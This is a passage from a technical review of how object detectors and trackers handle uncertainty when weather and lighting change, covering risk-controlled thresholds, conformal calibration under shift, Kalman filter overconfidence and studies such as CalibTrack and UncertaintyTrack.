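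The guarantee also depends on whether the average is over images or objects. Suppose one image shows ten pedestrians, all detected, and another shows a single pedestrian, who is missed. The miss rate is 50% when averaged over images but 9% when averaged over pedestrians. A limit on the per-image average therefore gives a lone pedestrian in one image as much weight as a whole crowd in another.

### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

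The same study used risk control on images of real weather, with a limit of 20% missed objects per image. On DAWN, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in each condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

Correcting the miss rate led to many more false detections on BDD100K, where a threshold set on clear-day images had missed too many objects at night. Thresholds fitted to night images brought the miss rate back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image, more than a car could practically brake for. The miss rate could not be brought much lower, because 11% to 18% of objects had no matching detection even at a threshold of 0.001.

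Using separate thresholds also requires the car to identify its current conditions. The study's attempts to identify the weather from camera images failed to isolate fog. Images within each kind of weather must still be exchangeable, so thresholds fitted to light fog may fail in dense fog.

### Repairing the guarantee without new labels

An engineer who has no labels for the new conditions can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble those conditions. Suppose a calibration set contains 80 clear images and 20 foggy ones, but half the images in use are foggy. The correct weight is the likelihood ratio, which is how common a type of image is in use divided by how common it is in the calibration set. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for clear images and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for foggy ones, so each foggy error counts four times as much as a clear one when the engineer sets the margin.

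This weighting restores the guarantee if the ratio is correct and only the mix of images has changed, not the relation between an image and its correct labels. The calibration set must also include examples of every condition met in use. If it contains no foggy images, for example, weighting can't correct for fog.

A simpler variant fixes the weights in advance, based on a guess about which calibration data is most relevant. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a test on artificial data with sudden changes, where such weights lowered the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, just under the 20% limit. The remaining error depends on how far the new data differs from the weighted calibration data, which is unknown in practice. The paper found no earlier work that applied weighting to a detector's confidence threshold in changing weather.

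In *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) present a method that guarantees coverage for several overlapping groups at once. For a detector, these might be night scenes, rain and cyclists. The guarantee also holds after a shift if the likelihood ratio between the new and old data is a weighted sum of the chosen groups, such as when rain becomes twice as common. It would not cover snow if snow was not one of the groups. Their experiments used income prediction and toxic comments, not images.

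Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, learn the weights from unlabelled test data. A classifier can calculate an error score for every possible class, so the unknown score of the true class must lie between the lowest and highest of these scores. They use these limits to bound the loss of coverage, and choose the weights that minimise the bound. The bound can be loose when the limits are far apart.

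They tested this on a small regression problem and on two image classification datasets, one with artificial corruptions and one of wildlife photographs. Extending it to detectors would take more work. A classifier has a finite list of classes, but the true edge of a box could be almost anywhere, so the highest possible error is uninformative. Objects the detector misses also have no scores.

Pseudo-labels are another way to use unlabelled images. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) treats the classifier's own answers on the new images as correct and calibrates on those. The analysis assumes that each class stays as common as before and that its features move only a limited distance. Even then, the guaranteed coverage is lower when the shift is larger or when the classifier made more errors before the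 shift.

Because a classifier agrees with its own answers, this calibration makes the prediction sets too small. The remedy that Siahkali and colleagues propose replaces the least certain pseudo-labels with random classes, which makes the sets larger. On small photographs from ten classes, with altered colours and added noise, the target was 80%:

| Calibration | Coverage, moderate shift | Mean set size | Coverage, strong shift | Mean set size |
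|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labelled data | 52% | 0.86 | 30% | 0.83 |
| Pseudo-labels | 49% | 0.80 | 29% | 0.79 |
| Pseudo-labels, partly random | 91% | 3.84 | 78% | 4.84 |
| True labels for the new images | 80% | 2.34 | 80% | 5.06 |

Plain pseudo-labels were slightly worse than no adjustment. Partly random pseudo-labels brought coverage much closer to the target, but at the moderate shift they produced sets 64% larger than necessary, and on handwritten digits with the strongest shift they reached only 53% coverage. These experiments used only classifiers. If a detector supplied its own labels, they would also leave out every object it missed, so risk control would record no misses and would not lower the threshold.

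Online adjustment changes the margin after each result instead of estimating the shift. To target a miss rate of 10%, the system might widen the margin by 0.9 pixels after every miss and narrow it by 0.1 pixels after every success. If the margin is 9 pixels wider after 1,000 objects, there were 109 misses, a rate of 10.9%. As long as the margin stays within a fixed range, the long-run miss rate approaches 10% for any sequence of errors, even if they are not exchangeable.

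The method can still miss many objects in a row when fog first appears, because the guarantee covers only the long-run average. The method also needs each object's true position soon after the prediction. A car might get this for some objects from a more accurate sensor at close range, but not for a pedestrian that none of its sensors detected.

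## How does a tracker turn detector errors into false certainty?

A tracker combines many detections of the same object, so its position estimate should be more accurate than any one of them. It also calculates the estimate's variance, which shrinks with every detection. But the calculation relies on an assumed detection error and usually treats the errors in different frames as independent. Both assumptions can fail in fog, and the tracker can report a small variance for a position that is far off.

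Detector errors can do damage at every step of the tracking cycle, from updating and matching tracks to starting and ending them.

### Updating one coordinate

Take only the horizontal position of a pedestrian. The Kalman filter has a predicted position m with variance P, and it receives a detection at position z with an assumed variance R, the one-coordinate version of the measurement covariance. The update is

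K = P / (P + R)

new position = m + K × (z − m)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

K is the weight of the detection, and the difference z − m is called the innovation. If P is 4 and R is 1, the weight is 0.8. If the prediction is at pixel 100 and the detection is at pixel 102, the new position is 101.6, with a variance of 0.8. Before the next frame, the filter adds variance to account for unpredictable movement. If it adds 3.2, the predicted variance is 4 again and the cycle repeats.

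Now suppose that fog raises the true variance of the detections to 16 while the filter still assumes 1. The error in the new position is 0.2 times the prediction error plus 0.8 times the detection error. If the two are independent,

real variance = 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 16 = 10.4

The actual error variance is 13 times the reported variance, so an interval meant to contain the true position 95% of the time would contain it only 41% of the time. The correct weight for the detection was 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, which would have given a variance of 3.2. Even ignoring the detection would have been better, because the prediction alone had a variance of 4.

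The update does not correct this by itself, because the formula for the new variance contains P and R but not z. Even if the detections jumped around by 20 pixels, the filter would still output 0.8, as long as it accepted them.

*Deep LG-Track* (Meng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that most trackers use the same measurement covariance for every detection. Others scale it by the shape of the box with preset coefficients. Lee and Waslander point out that this gives wide objects a larger assumed error than tall ones, which can cause problems on roads with both cars and pedestrians. Neither method adjusts the covariance for the weather.

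### Matching with the wrong variances

Many trackers use a gate, which stops a track from being matched to any detection too far from the track's predicted position. In the example, the filter calculates an innovation variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so a 95% gate accepts detections within 4.4 pixels of the prediction. In fog the real variance is 4 + 16 = 20, so the gate rejects 33% of the correct detections.

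The problem grows with the number of coordinates. Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, introduced DeepSORT, whose gate covers the box's centre, height and aspect ratio. It accepts a detection if

(z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m) ≤ 9.4877

where S is the covariance that the filter expects for the innovation. A correct detection passes 95% of the time if S is right. If the real covariance is four times as large, the gate rejects 67% of correct detections.

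The tracker may still recover the object after rejecting a detection. It continues the track on prediction alone, so the variance grows and the next gate widens, from 4.4 to 5.6 pixels in the one-coordinate example. But the rejected detection may start a second track for the same pedestrian, or a neighbour's detection may fall inside the gate and cause an identity switch.

A tracker can also wrongly favor a track because its position is more uncertain. Suppose a detection lies 4 pixels from one track, with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, and 10 pixels from another, with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The detection is two standard deviations from the first track but only one from the second, so the tracker assigns it to the second. DeepSORT therefore matches the most recently seen tracks first.

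Trackers that match by box overlap have a similar weakness. For a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide, a 7-pixel horizontal error reduces the IoU to 0.18, which is too low for ByteTrack because it rejects any match below 0.2. Lee and Waslander found that too little overlap between detections and tracks caused many identity switches.

A wrong match reduces the reported variance just as a correct one does. Suppose two pedestrians cross paths, and the detections at pixels 97.5 and 102.5 are equally likely to belong to a track predicted at pixel 100. A tracker that picks one of them reports position 98 or 102, with a variance of 0.8 either way. Gammelli and colleagues describe an alternative, joint probabilistic data association, which averages over the possible matches and adds the variance between the positions they give to the reported variance. Here it would report pixel 100 with a variance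 of 0.8 + 4 = 4.8. This method takes more computation, and the amount grows quickly in crowded scenes.

### Errors that persist

If detection errors are independent, averaging over several frames removes most of them. If n errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If a tracker averages detections from ten frames, each with an error variance of 16, the variance of the average is 1.6 if the errors are independent but 13.1 if the correlation between them is 0.8. At that correlation, adding more frames cannot reduce the variance below 12.8. A tracker that treats the ten errors as independent would report a standard deviation of 1.3 pixels instead of 3.6, and its 95% interval would contain the true position only about half the time, even if the variance it used for each detection were exactly right.

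Consecutive video frames are so alike that the detector's errors in them are likely to be correlated. If fog hides a pedestrian's feet, the detector may place the lower edge of the box too high in every frame. A camera with a higher frame rate would supply more detections but little new information.

In one remedy that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the filter estimates a slowly changing offset along with the position. But with a single camera, a pedestrian at pixel 110 can produce the same detections as one at pixel 100 with an offset of 10 pixels. Telling these cases apart requires other information, such as data from a second sensor.

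### Starting and ending tracks

DeepSORT starts a tentative track for every unmatched detection and deletes the track unless a detection matches it in each of its first three frames. This filters out brief false alarms but not persistent ones. A false detection with a 10% chance of recurring in each frame has a 1% chance of appearing in both of the next two frames. A reflection with a 90% chance of recurring in each frame has an 81% chance of appearing in both.

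DeepSORT keeps an established track for up to 30 frames without a match. If a detector randomly missed a pedestrian in half of all frames, it would almost never miss 30 in a row. But if thick fog hides the pedestrian completely, the tracker, running at 30 frames per second, deletes the track after one second.

Keeping tracks longer can increase false positives. On MOT16, a set of pedestrian videos, DeepSORT made 781 identity switches, compared with 1,423 for its predecessor SORT, but its false positives rose from 8,698 to 12,852. Wojke and colleagues found that most of these came from occasional false detections on fixed parts of the scene, which the tracker could join into fairly stable, stationary tracks because of its long retention time. The rest of the system can then treat such a track as a person standing still.

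### What a change in scores does

Trackers use confidence scores at several steps. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) splits detections into high-scoring and low-scoring ones, with a default threshold of 0.6. It first matches the high-scoring detections with all existing tracks, then tries to match the remaining tracks with the low-scoring ones. The second round uses only box overlap, because appearance is unreliable when a person is blurred or half-hidden. ByteTrack then discards any unmatched low-scoring detections and starts new tracks only from unmatched high-scoring ones.

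In one example from the ByteTrack paper, a pedestrian's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as other people block the view. A tracker with a single threshold of 0.5 loses the pedestrian, but ByteTrack's second round of matching keeps the track. On MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos, ByteTrack made 159 identity switches, compared with 291 for SORT. Its results also changed less than SORT's as the threshold moved between 0.2 and 0.8. According to *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, ByteTrack and its derivatives are now central to the best trackers.

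This design partly protects existing tracks from falling scores, but it doesn't protect new objects. If fog lowers all pedestrians' scores to 0.4, ByteTrack can continue to follow someone it was already tracking. Someone who first appears in the fog never gets a track, even if the detector finds them in every frame. Scoring above the threshold once may not be enough either, because ByteTrack matches a new track only with high-scored detections during a probationary period.

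More clutter can make the tracker report pedestrians who aren't there. On a wet evening, a reflection that the detector scores at 0.7 can start a track, and low-scoring clutter near a predicted position can keep a track going after the pedestrian has left.

Some trackers also use the score to set the measurement variance. In Deep LG-Track, a detection with score s multiplies the preset covariance by

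0.6 / s if s is above 0.6

e^(1 − s) otherwise

The second line has a different exponent for tracks that have been lost for a long time. For other tracks, the multiplier is 0.67 at a score of 0.9 and 2.0 at a score of 0.3. It ranges only from 0.6 to 2.7, a factor of 4.5, so it could not represent the sixteenfold increase in the fog example. If the detector remains overconfident in fog, the multiplier may hardly change.

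Meng and colleagues also show detections in a crowd with high class confidence but location confidences of only 0.06 and 0.04. Their tracker uses location confidence when matching, but the variance formula uses only the detection score.

Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian (2026), in *CalibTrack*, measured how well a score-based variance works when conditions change. They tracked pedestrians with several cameras and divided part of the assumed variance by the detection score. They then calculated the ratio of squared error to stated variance, where 1 is ideal and a higher value means overconfidence. On the WildTrack dataset, the ratio was 1.5 in clear images and averaged 2.7 with simulated bad weather, image noise and discoloured lenses. On MultiviewX, a synthetic dataset, it rose from 0.9 to 1.3. They trained a separate detector for each condition, so a detector trained only on clear images might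 do worse.

### Testing the filter while it runs

Because the filter predicts how large its innovations should be, a system can check that prediction without labels. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) for one coordinate is

NIS = (z − m)² / (P + R)

This ratio averages 1 if the assumed variances are right. For several coordinates, DeepSORT compares the corresponding quantity with its gate, and the average should equal the number of coordinates. In the fog example, the ratio would average 20 / 5 = 4, which clearly shows that something is wrong.

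Gammelli and colleagues describe a vehicle whose camera detections repeatedly fail this test in heavy rain while its radar detections pass. The system increases the camera's assumed variance, which gives the radar more weight, and lowers that variance again once the rain clears. In the fog example, an NIS of 4 would suggest raising R from 1 to 16, which would reduce the detection's weight to the correct 0.2.

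But the NIS does not show which variance is wrong. The innovations would also have a variance of 20 if the detections were as accurate as assumed but the pedestrian had started to move erratically, raising the variance of the prediction to 19. The tracker should then follow the pedestrian more closely, with a weight of 0.95, but increasing R would make it follow less closely.

The test also needs enough frames. *PlugTrack* (2025) calculates the NIS separately for each box coordinate and averages it over three frames. This short window responds quickly, but the average exceeds 2 about 11% of the time even when the filter is perfectly specified and the innovations are independent. A longer window would be more reliable but slower to detect sudden fog.

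Gating can hide the mismatch, because the largest innovations never reach the update. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns that the usual interpretation of the NIS is invalid for detections that have passed a gate. In the fog example, the detections inside the 95% gate have an average NIS of 1.12, which is close to the usual target of 1, but the correct target after gating is 0.76. An engineer should therefore calculate the NIS before gating or adjust the target, and also monitor how many detections the gate rejects.

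Persistent errors are harder to find. If every detection is 10 pixels too far left, the track settles 10 pixels too far left too, and the innovations become small. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports an example from simulated radio tracking of drones. The NIS averaged 0.55 against an expected 3, which suggested that the filter was too cautious. But the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), which compares the filter's stated covariance with its real error, averaged 23.29 against an expected 4. The filter was heavily overconfident because its two-dimensional model left out effects that influenced the measurements.

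The innovation test also can't reveal an object that the detector never reports, because without a detection there is no innovation.

### Overconfidence without a change of conditions

The NEES requires the object's true position, so it is only available on labelled data. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) used it to test Kalman trackers on nuScenes. In a consistent filter, the NEES exceeds its 95% limit 5% of the time. In three versions with process and measurement noise tuned together for tracking accuracy, it exceeded the limit 94% to 98% of the time. None of the trackers tested was consistent. Poly-MOT, an established tracker with hand-tuned noise, produced mathematically invalid covariances.

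Osterburg and colleagues tuned and tested these versions on the same data, so a distribution shift cannot explain the result. A likely reason is that tracking accuracy barely depends on the overall size of the variances. A predicted variance of 0.04 and a measurement variance of 0.01 give a detection the same weight, 0.8, as variances of 4 and 1. The estimated positions are then identical, but the filter's updated variance is 0.008 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. These trackers matched boxes by their overlap in three dimensions, so the smaller variances did not restrict which detections could match a track.

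The most consistent version took its measurement covariance from the detector's real errors on nuScenes. Its NEES exceeded the limit 25% of the time overall, ranging from 20% for cars to 45% for buses. The best tuned version had slightly higher tracking accuracy, 73.8 compared with 73.5, but its errors were typically about 15 times as large as stated. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have favored the far more overconfident tracker.

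### Following a single object

A single-object tracker receives a box around one object in the first frame and must find that object in the rest of the video. Most such trackers compare a stored picture of the object, called the template, with each new frame. The confidence score usually reflects how well the best location matches the template. *UncTrack*, by Yao, Guo and colleagues (2025), also estimates a standard deviation for each corner coordinate of the box, much as a variance head does for a detector.

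Neither number directly measures whether the tracker is following the right object. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the corner uncertainty rises when something blocks the target. But if the tracked cyclist passes behind a van and another in a similar jacket rides out, the second cyclist may match the template well and have clearly visible edges. The tracker can then switch to the second cyclist with high confidence and low corner uncertainty.

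Updating the template can make the mistake permanent. Trackers update it because objects turn, change shape and move into different light, and many use only high-confidence frames to keep out bad examples. A frame in which the tracker matches the distractor with high confidence passes this check. If a tracker replaces 10% of its template in each frame, 65% of the template comes from the distractor after ten frames. The distractor then matches the template better, which raises confidence further.

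UncTrack checks whether each new estimate is reliable by comparing it with a memory of earlier views, then adds high-confidence views to that memory. This can catch a sudden change in appearance, but a similar-looking distractor could still enter the memory. A multi-object tracker has some protection because the distractor normally has its own track, which competes for the distractor's detections. A single-object tracker usually has no second track to claim them.

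## Does better uncertainty make tracking more reliable under changed conditions?

A tracker that assumes the same error for every detection cannot allow for boxes that fog has made less accurate. Several studies have tried giving the tracker a separate error estimate for each box. Most judge it by how well it follows objects, not by whether its error estimates are right. Few train in one set of conditions and test in another.

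### What tracking scores measure

Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) adds up three kinds of error over all frames:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false positives + identity switches) / true objects

It is negative if the errors outnumber the objects. IDF1 puts more weight on identity. It pairs each real object with at most one track for the whole video. Detections that fit this pairing count as IDTP, all other detections as IDFP, and the object's remaining appearances as IDFN:

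IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) is the square root of the product of detection accuracy and association accuracy, averaged over several IoU thresholds. Association accuracy measures how much of an object's path is covered by a single track.

Suppose a pedestrian is visible for 100 frames. One tracker finds the pedestrian in every frame but assigns a new identity halfway through, while another loses the pedestrian halfway through. If the boxes are perfect, the scores are:

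| Error | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New identity after 50 frames | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| No detections after 50 frames | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

None of these formulas uses the variance that the tracker reports. Two trackers that output the same boxes and identities get the same scores, even if one estimates its error at 1 pixel and the other at 50.

### Four changes to existing trackers

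UncertaintyTrack, which Lee and Waslander published in 2024, was an early attempt to use a detector's own error estimates. They added a variance head to the YOLOX detector and made four changes to the tracker:

- The Kalman filter uses the predicted covariance of each box instead of a preset one.
- The tracker drops a detection if the 95% error ellipse around either of two opposite corners is too large compared with the box.
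- In an extra round of matching, the tracker enlarges both the new boxes and the last boxes of unmatched tracks to the outer limits of their ellipses.
- This extra round matches the most certain boxes first.

Enlarging the boxes makes it easier to match small objects. For the 10-pixel-wide pedestrian in the earlier example, whose box was 7 pixels off, adding 3 pixels to each side of both boxes raises the IoU from 0.18 to 0.39.

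On the BDD100K validation videos, the changes reduced ByteTrack's identity switches from 46,732 to 37,682 and raised mMOTA (the average MOTA over all classes) from 32.5 to 35.1. Missed objects fell by 6,616, but false positives rose by 5,324, from 21,775 to 27,099, which offset most of the reduction in missed objects.

Most of the improvement came from the enlarged boxes. Using the predicted covariance only in the Kalman filter lowered mMOTA slightly, to 32.4, and reduced identity switches by only 0.6%. Lee and Waslander suspect that a Gaussian distribution does not describe the real errors well. A comparison with boxes enlarged by a fixed percentage would help show how much of the benefit depends on the uncertainty estimates.

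The baseline was also weak. On the BDD100K test set, the version based on ByteTrack made 73,124 identity switches, while three established trackers, including the published ByteTrack, each made between 13,626 and 15,466. Its mMOTA was 33.5, compared with 40.1 to 42.4 for the others. Lee and Waslander point out that the established trackers use learned measures of similarity and theirs does not.

Unlike most such studies, UncertaintyTrack measured the quality of the detector's box uncertainty estimates. The average NLL was 12.6 on MOT17 and 640 on BDD100K. An average of 640 is possible only if some true edges lie more than ten stated standard deviations from the prediction, so the detector was sometimes extremely overconfident. Yet UncertaintyTrack improved ByteTrack's mMOTA more on BDD100K, where the NLL was worse, than on MOT17 (2.6 points versus 0.6). BDD100K includes varied weather, but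 the study does not report results separately for each condition or for weather missing from the training data.

The benefit also depended on the detector. With BayesOD in place of the modified YOLOX, the four changes reduced ByteTrack's identity switches by 8% but more than tripled its false positives, and mMOTA fell from 16.6 to 12.1.

### Cheaper estimates of box error

A variance head requires extra training. *UTrack* (Solano-Carrillo, Sattler and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using the candidate boxes that non-maximum suppression normally throws away. For each object, it calculates how much the overlapping candidates vary in position, width and height, and uses these variances in the Kalman filter.

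On the test videos of DanceTrack, which show groups of similarly dressed dancers, this raised the HOTA of the BoT-SORT tracker from 53.8 to 55.8. MOTA stayed at 89.7, so the improvement was in keeping identities apart. Speed fell from about 32 to 27 frames per second. On MOT20, which shows dense crowds, the ordinary tracker tended to do better. Solano-Carrillo and colleagues suggest that heavy overlap between people makes the variances inaccurate.

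The spread of the candidate boxes does not directly measure error. If fog hides a pedestrian's feet, all the boxes may end too high and still agree closely. UTrack's evaluation used only tracking scores, which could not reveal whether this happened. Solano-Carrillo and colleagues altered the images only by swapping two random pixels in each frame, so their results give little evidence about fog or darkness.

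Deep LG-Track uses an even simpler rule, which adjusts the measurement covariance using only the detection score and, for lost tracks, how long the object has been missing. On the MOT17 training videos, Meng and colleagues found that this rule alone raised HOTA from 77.72 to 78.06. Adding it to ByteTrack raised HOTA by 0.97. An older score-based rule raised ByteTrack's HOTA slightly more, by 1.04, but lowered HOTA by about 0.3 in both BoT-SORT and the predecessor of Deep LG-Track. A rule's effect depends on the rest of the tracker, so a gain in one tracker is weak evidence that the rule describes the detector's errors.

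For a detection with a score of 0.3, Meng and colleagues' rule normally multiplies the measurement covariance by 2.0, but by only 1.4 if the track has been missing for the maximum time. A longer absence does not make the detection more accurate. They lower the covariance to give the new detection more weight, because the prediction has become worse. This may improve the position estimate, but it also reduces the updated variance, which a poor prediction should increase. They tested the rule on MOT17 and MOT20, but measured only tracking scores and did not change the conditions.

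### A learned covariance for several cameras

In CalibTrack, Roberts and colleagues measured both tracking and the accuracy of the covariance. Their system tracks pedestrians with six or seven overlapping cameras. It converts each detection into a ground position using the bottom of the box and a distance estimate. The covariance affects which detections the system treats as the same person, how much weight each camera gets, and how the tracker updates its estimate.

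A small network computes the covariance of each detection from ten inputs, including distance, box size, detection score and the disagreement between distance estimates. This takes about 0.002 milliseconds per detection. The training loss combines NLL with two penalties. One applies when the predicted variances are too large or too small on average in any of the training conditions, and the other applies when the error ellipses contain too many or too few of the true positions.

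Roberts and colleagues compared this network with three simpler methods: a hand-tuned rule in which the assumed error grows with distance, a score-based rule that divides part of the assumed variance by the detection score, and a single multiplier for all the hand-tuned covariances. They used an image generator to add rain, snow, fog and dust to the videos, and tested image noise and discoloured lenses. The table shows results on WildTrack for one of the three trackers tested, with the six changed conditions averaged. The error ratio is again squared error divided by stated variance, ideally 1. Coverage is the share of true positions inside the stated ellipse, ideally 86.5%.

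| Covariance | IDF1, clear | IDF1, changed | Error ratio, clear | Error ratio, changed | Coverage, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 95.5 | 75.8 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 90% |
| Score-based | 84.4 | 75.4 | 1.47 | 2.73 | 86% |
| Single multiplier | 91.2 | 73.2 | 4.00 | 7.67 | 66% |
| Learned | 89.6 | 77.6 | 1.13 | 1.58 | 85% |

The learned covariance gave the best tracking in changed conditions, but the hand-tuned rule was better in clear images. The test covered only 40 frames, or 20 seconds of video. When Roberts and colleagues repeated it on five parts of the video and averaged the results across all three trackers, the learned covariance raised IDF1 in changed conditions by 2.6 points over the hand-tuned rule and 3.6 over the score-based one. On MultiviewX, a more crowded synthetic dataset, the advantages were smaller and less consistent.

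In a separate experiment with the same tracker, the learned covariance performed worst in rain. Its error ratio was 1.1 in clear images, 1.6 in dust and 2.3 in rain, and the tracker's IDF1 was 90, 76 and 70 respectively.

The single multiplier did badly partly because Roberts and colleagues left out the most extreme errors when they fitted it, which reduced the multiplier for WildTrack to 0.11 and made the covariances far too small. For a fairer comparison, they also fitted a separate multiplier for each condition. When they divided the detections into five groups by score, this scaling was still overconfident for the lowest-scored detections and underconfident for the highest-scored ones.

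A single multiplier cannot suit both good and poor detections. Suppose half the detections have a true variance of 1 and half have a variance of 16, but the tracker assumes the same variance for all. The best common value is the average, 8.5. The error ratio is then 1.9 for the poor detections and 0.12 for the good ones, even though it averages 1 overall. The tracker therefore gives too much weight to the poor detections and too little to the good ones. The learned covariance's accuracy varied less between the score groups because it used more information about each detection.

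### How much did the conditions really change?

Roberts and colleagues trained a separate detector and distance estimator for each condition, but only one covariance network per dataset, on all the conditions together. The main test therefore shows that a learned covariance can handle several known conditions, but not whether it works in unfamiliar ones.

In a further test, closer to a real shift, they trained the covariance network without one of the six conditions, tested on that condition, and repeated this for each one. On WildTrack, the learned covariance still tracked better on average than the score-based rule and the single multiplier, but the hand-tuned rule had a better MOTA. On MultiviewX, the learned covariance's IDF1 was 0.3 points above the hand-tuned rule's and 0.4 below the single multiplier's. The detector had still been trained on the omitted weather, so the test did not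 cover weather that was new to both the detector and the covariance network, such as a car's first snowstorm.

The tracker can also estimate the measurement covariance from its own innovations. Roberts and colleagues added this to the hand-tuned rule on WildTrack. In fog, IDF1 rose from 72.7 to 80.3, compared with 77.9 for the learned covariance. But average MOTA across all six changed conditions fell from 74.3 to 73.4, so the method did not help consistently.

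The learned covariance needs no retraining when a camera fails, because it is estimated separately for each detection. Tracking still gets worse, because an accurate covariance for the remaining detections cannot replace the missing views. In clear images, removing one camera lowered IDF1 from 89.6 to 88.3 on WildTrack and from 83.9 to 78.4 on MultiviewX. With only two cameras left, IDF1 fell to 31.4 on WildTrack and 34.6 on MultiviewX.

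### Better tracking with a worse covariance

In the CalibTrack results, more accurate covariances did not always come with higher tracking scores. In clear WildTrack images, the hand-tuned rule had the highest IDF1, although its stated variances were about twice as large as they should have been. The single multiplier had a higher IDF1 than the learned covariance, 91.2 against 89.6, although the multiplier's stated variances were four times too small. In changed conditions on MultiviewX, the learned covariance had an almost perfect error ratio of 1.03, but with the same tracker its IDF1 was narrowly the lowest of the four methods.

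The choice of training loss had a similar effect. On WildTrack in changed conditions, training with NLL alone gave an error ratio of 1.47 and an IDF1 of 76.2. Adding the two calibration penalties raised IDF1 to 77.8 but worsened the error ratio to 1.58, so choosing the loss by tracking score would have given the less accurate covariance.

A tracker can score well even when its stated covariance is wrong. Variances of the wrong overall size can leave the position estimates unchanged, as with the trackers that Osterburg and colleagues tuned on nuScenes. A covariance that is too large also widens the gate, which can help a tracker keep an object after an unexpected movement. A wide gate may rarely let in the wrong person when people are far apart, but it can cause identity switches in a crowd. The best covariance for matching can therefore differ from the one that correctly describes the error.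 A tracking score helps in choosing a tracker, but the stated covariance has to be checked separately against true positions, in the conditions where the system will use it.

### Lost detections and lost identities in fog

Pouladi and colleagues added synthetic fog to videos of drones and ran the trackers ByteTrack and BoT-SORT on them, using detectors trained on clear images, foggy images or a mixture. They did not measure uncertainty, but readers can use their MOTA and IDF1 values to separate lost detections from lost identities.

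If a tracker's only errors are missed objects, MOTA equals recall, r, and IDF1 equals 2r / (1 + r). An IDF1 much lower than this indicates other errors, such as identity switches. The table gives MOTA followed by IDF1 for YOLO11s, the middle of the three detector sizes. Moderate and dense fog correspond to densities of 1.6 and 3.6 on the study's own scale.

| Video and tracker | Training images | Clear | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
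|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 06, ByteTrack | clear | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.980 / 0.990 | 0.140 / 0.246 |
| Video 06, ByteTrack | foggy | 0.980 / 0.990 | 0.950 / 0.974 | 0.960 / 0.980 |
| Video 03, ByteTrack | clear | 0.920 / 0.958 | 0.960 / 0.980 | 0.250 / 0.270 |
| Video 03, BoT-SORT | clear | 0.930 / 0.964 | 0.890 / 0.398 | 0.110 / 0.122 |
| Video 03, BoT-SORT | foggy | 0.970 / 0.985 | 0.910 / 0.402 | 0.860 / 0.899 |

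In dense fog on video 06, tracking with the detector trained on clear images had a MOTA of 0.140. Missed detections alone would give an IDF1 of 0.246, which is exactly the measured value. The tracker kept the drone's identity whenever it had a detection, but it had one in only 14% of frames. Training the detector on foggy images almost completely solved this problem. A better covariance could not have, because most frames had no detection to attach it to.

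In Video 03, BoT-SORT failed in a different way, by losing identity. Its MOTA in moderate fog was 0.890. If its only errors had been missed detections, its IDF1 would have been 0.942, but it was 0.398. ByteTrack kept the identity with the same detector. Training the detector on foggy images did not help BoT-SORT here, which suggests that the fault was in the tracker. BoT-SORT uses the background to correct for camera movement, and fog may have interfered with this. That explanation is uncertain, because with the fog-trained detector BoT-SORT kept identity much better in dense fog than in moderate fog.

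Pouladi and colleagues conclude that missed detections were the main cause of poor tracking in fog, and most of their results support this. They also tried using a restoration network to remove the fog from images before detection. In dense fog on video 06, this raised ByteTrack's MOTA from 0.140 to 0.485 with the detector trained on clear images, but lowered it from 0.960 to 0.645 with the one trained on foggy images. On video 02, a larger detector trained on clear images found nothing in dense fog. After restoration, MOTA was −0.578 because the detector made many false detections on the restored images.

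A tracker can also help with detections that are weak rather than missing. *COVTrack++* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) raises the score of a weak detection if it appears to continue an object that was tracked with high confidence in the previous frame. This can stop a track from flickering when a score briefly drops below the threshold. But the raised score is no longer independent evidence that the object is there. If the track began with a reflection, the same mechanism could help the false track continue.

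### Adapting a tracker to night and fog

Engineers can also train the tracker itself for new conditions. Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for single-object tracking in *UMDATrack*. They used an image generator to turn less than 2% of the frames in their daytime training videos into night, fog and rain scenes. As in FogTTA, a teacher version of the tracker labels the generated videos for a student version, which also learns from the original daytime labels. A small module for each kind of weather adjusts the tracker without retraining the whole network.

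The tests included both real and generated videos. The scores below are approximately the average IoU between the tracker's box and the true one, in percent. The last column gives the best score among the other trackers compared.

| Test videos | UMDATrack | Best other tracker |
|---|---|---|
| DTB70 with generated fog | 66.2 | 62.3 |
| DTB70 with generated darkness | 66.1 | 63.0 |
| NAT2021, real night | 54.6 | 53.1 |
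| UAVDark70, real night | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| AVisT, real poor visibility | 60.5 | 59.6 |

The method's lead was 3 to 4 points in the generated conditions but only 1 to 2 points in real ones, so part of it may come from learning what generated weather looks like. The method still helped on real night videos. On NAT2021, the tracker scored 49.1 without any of the method's components, 50.9 with the generated videos added, and 54.6 with the complete method.

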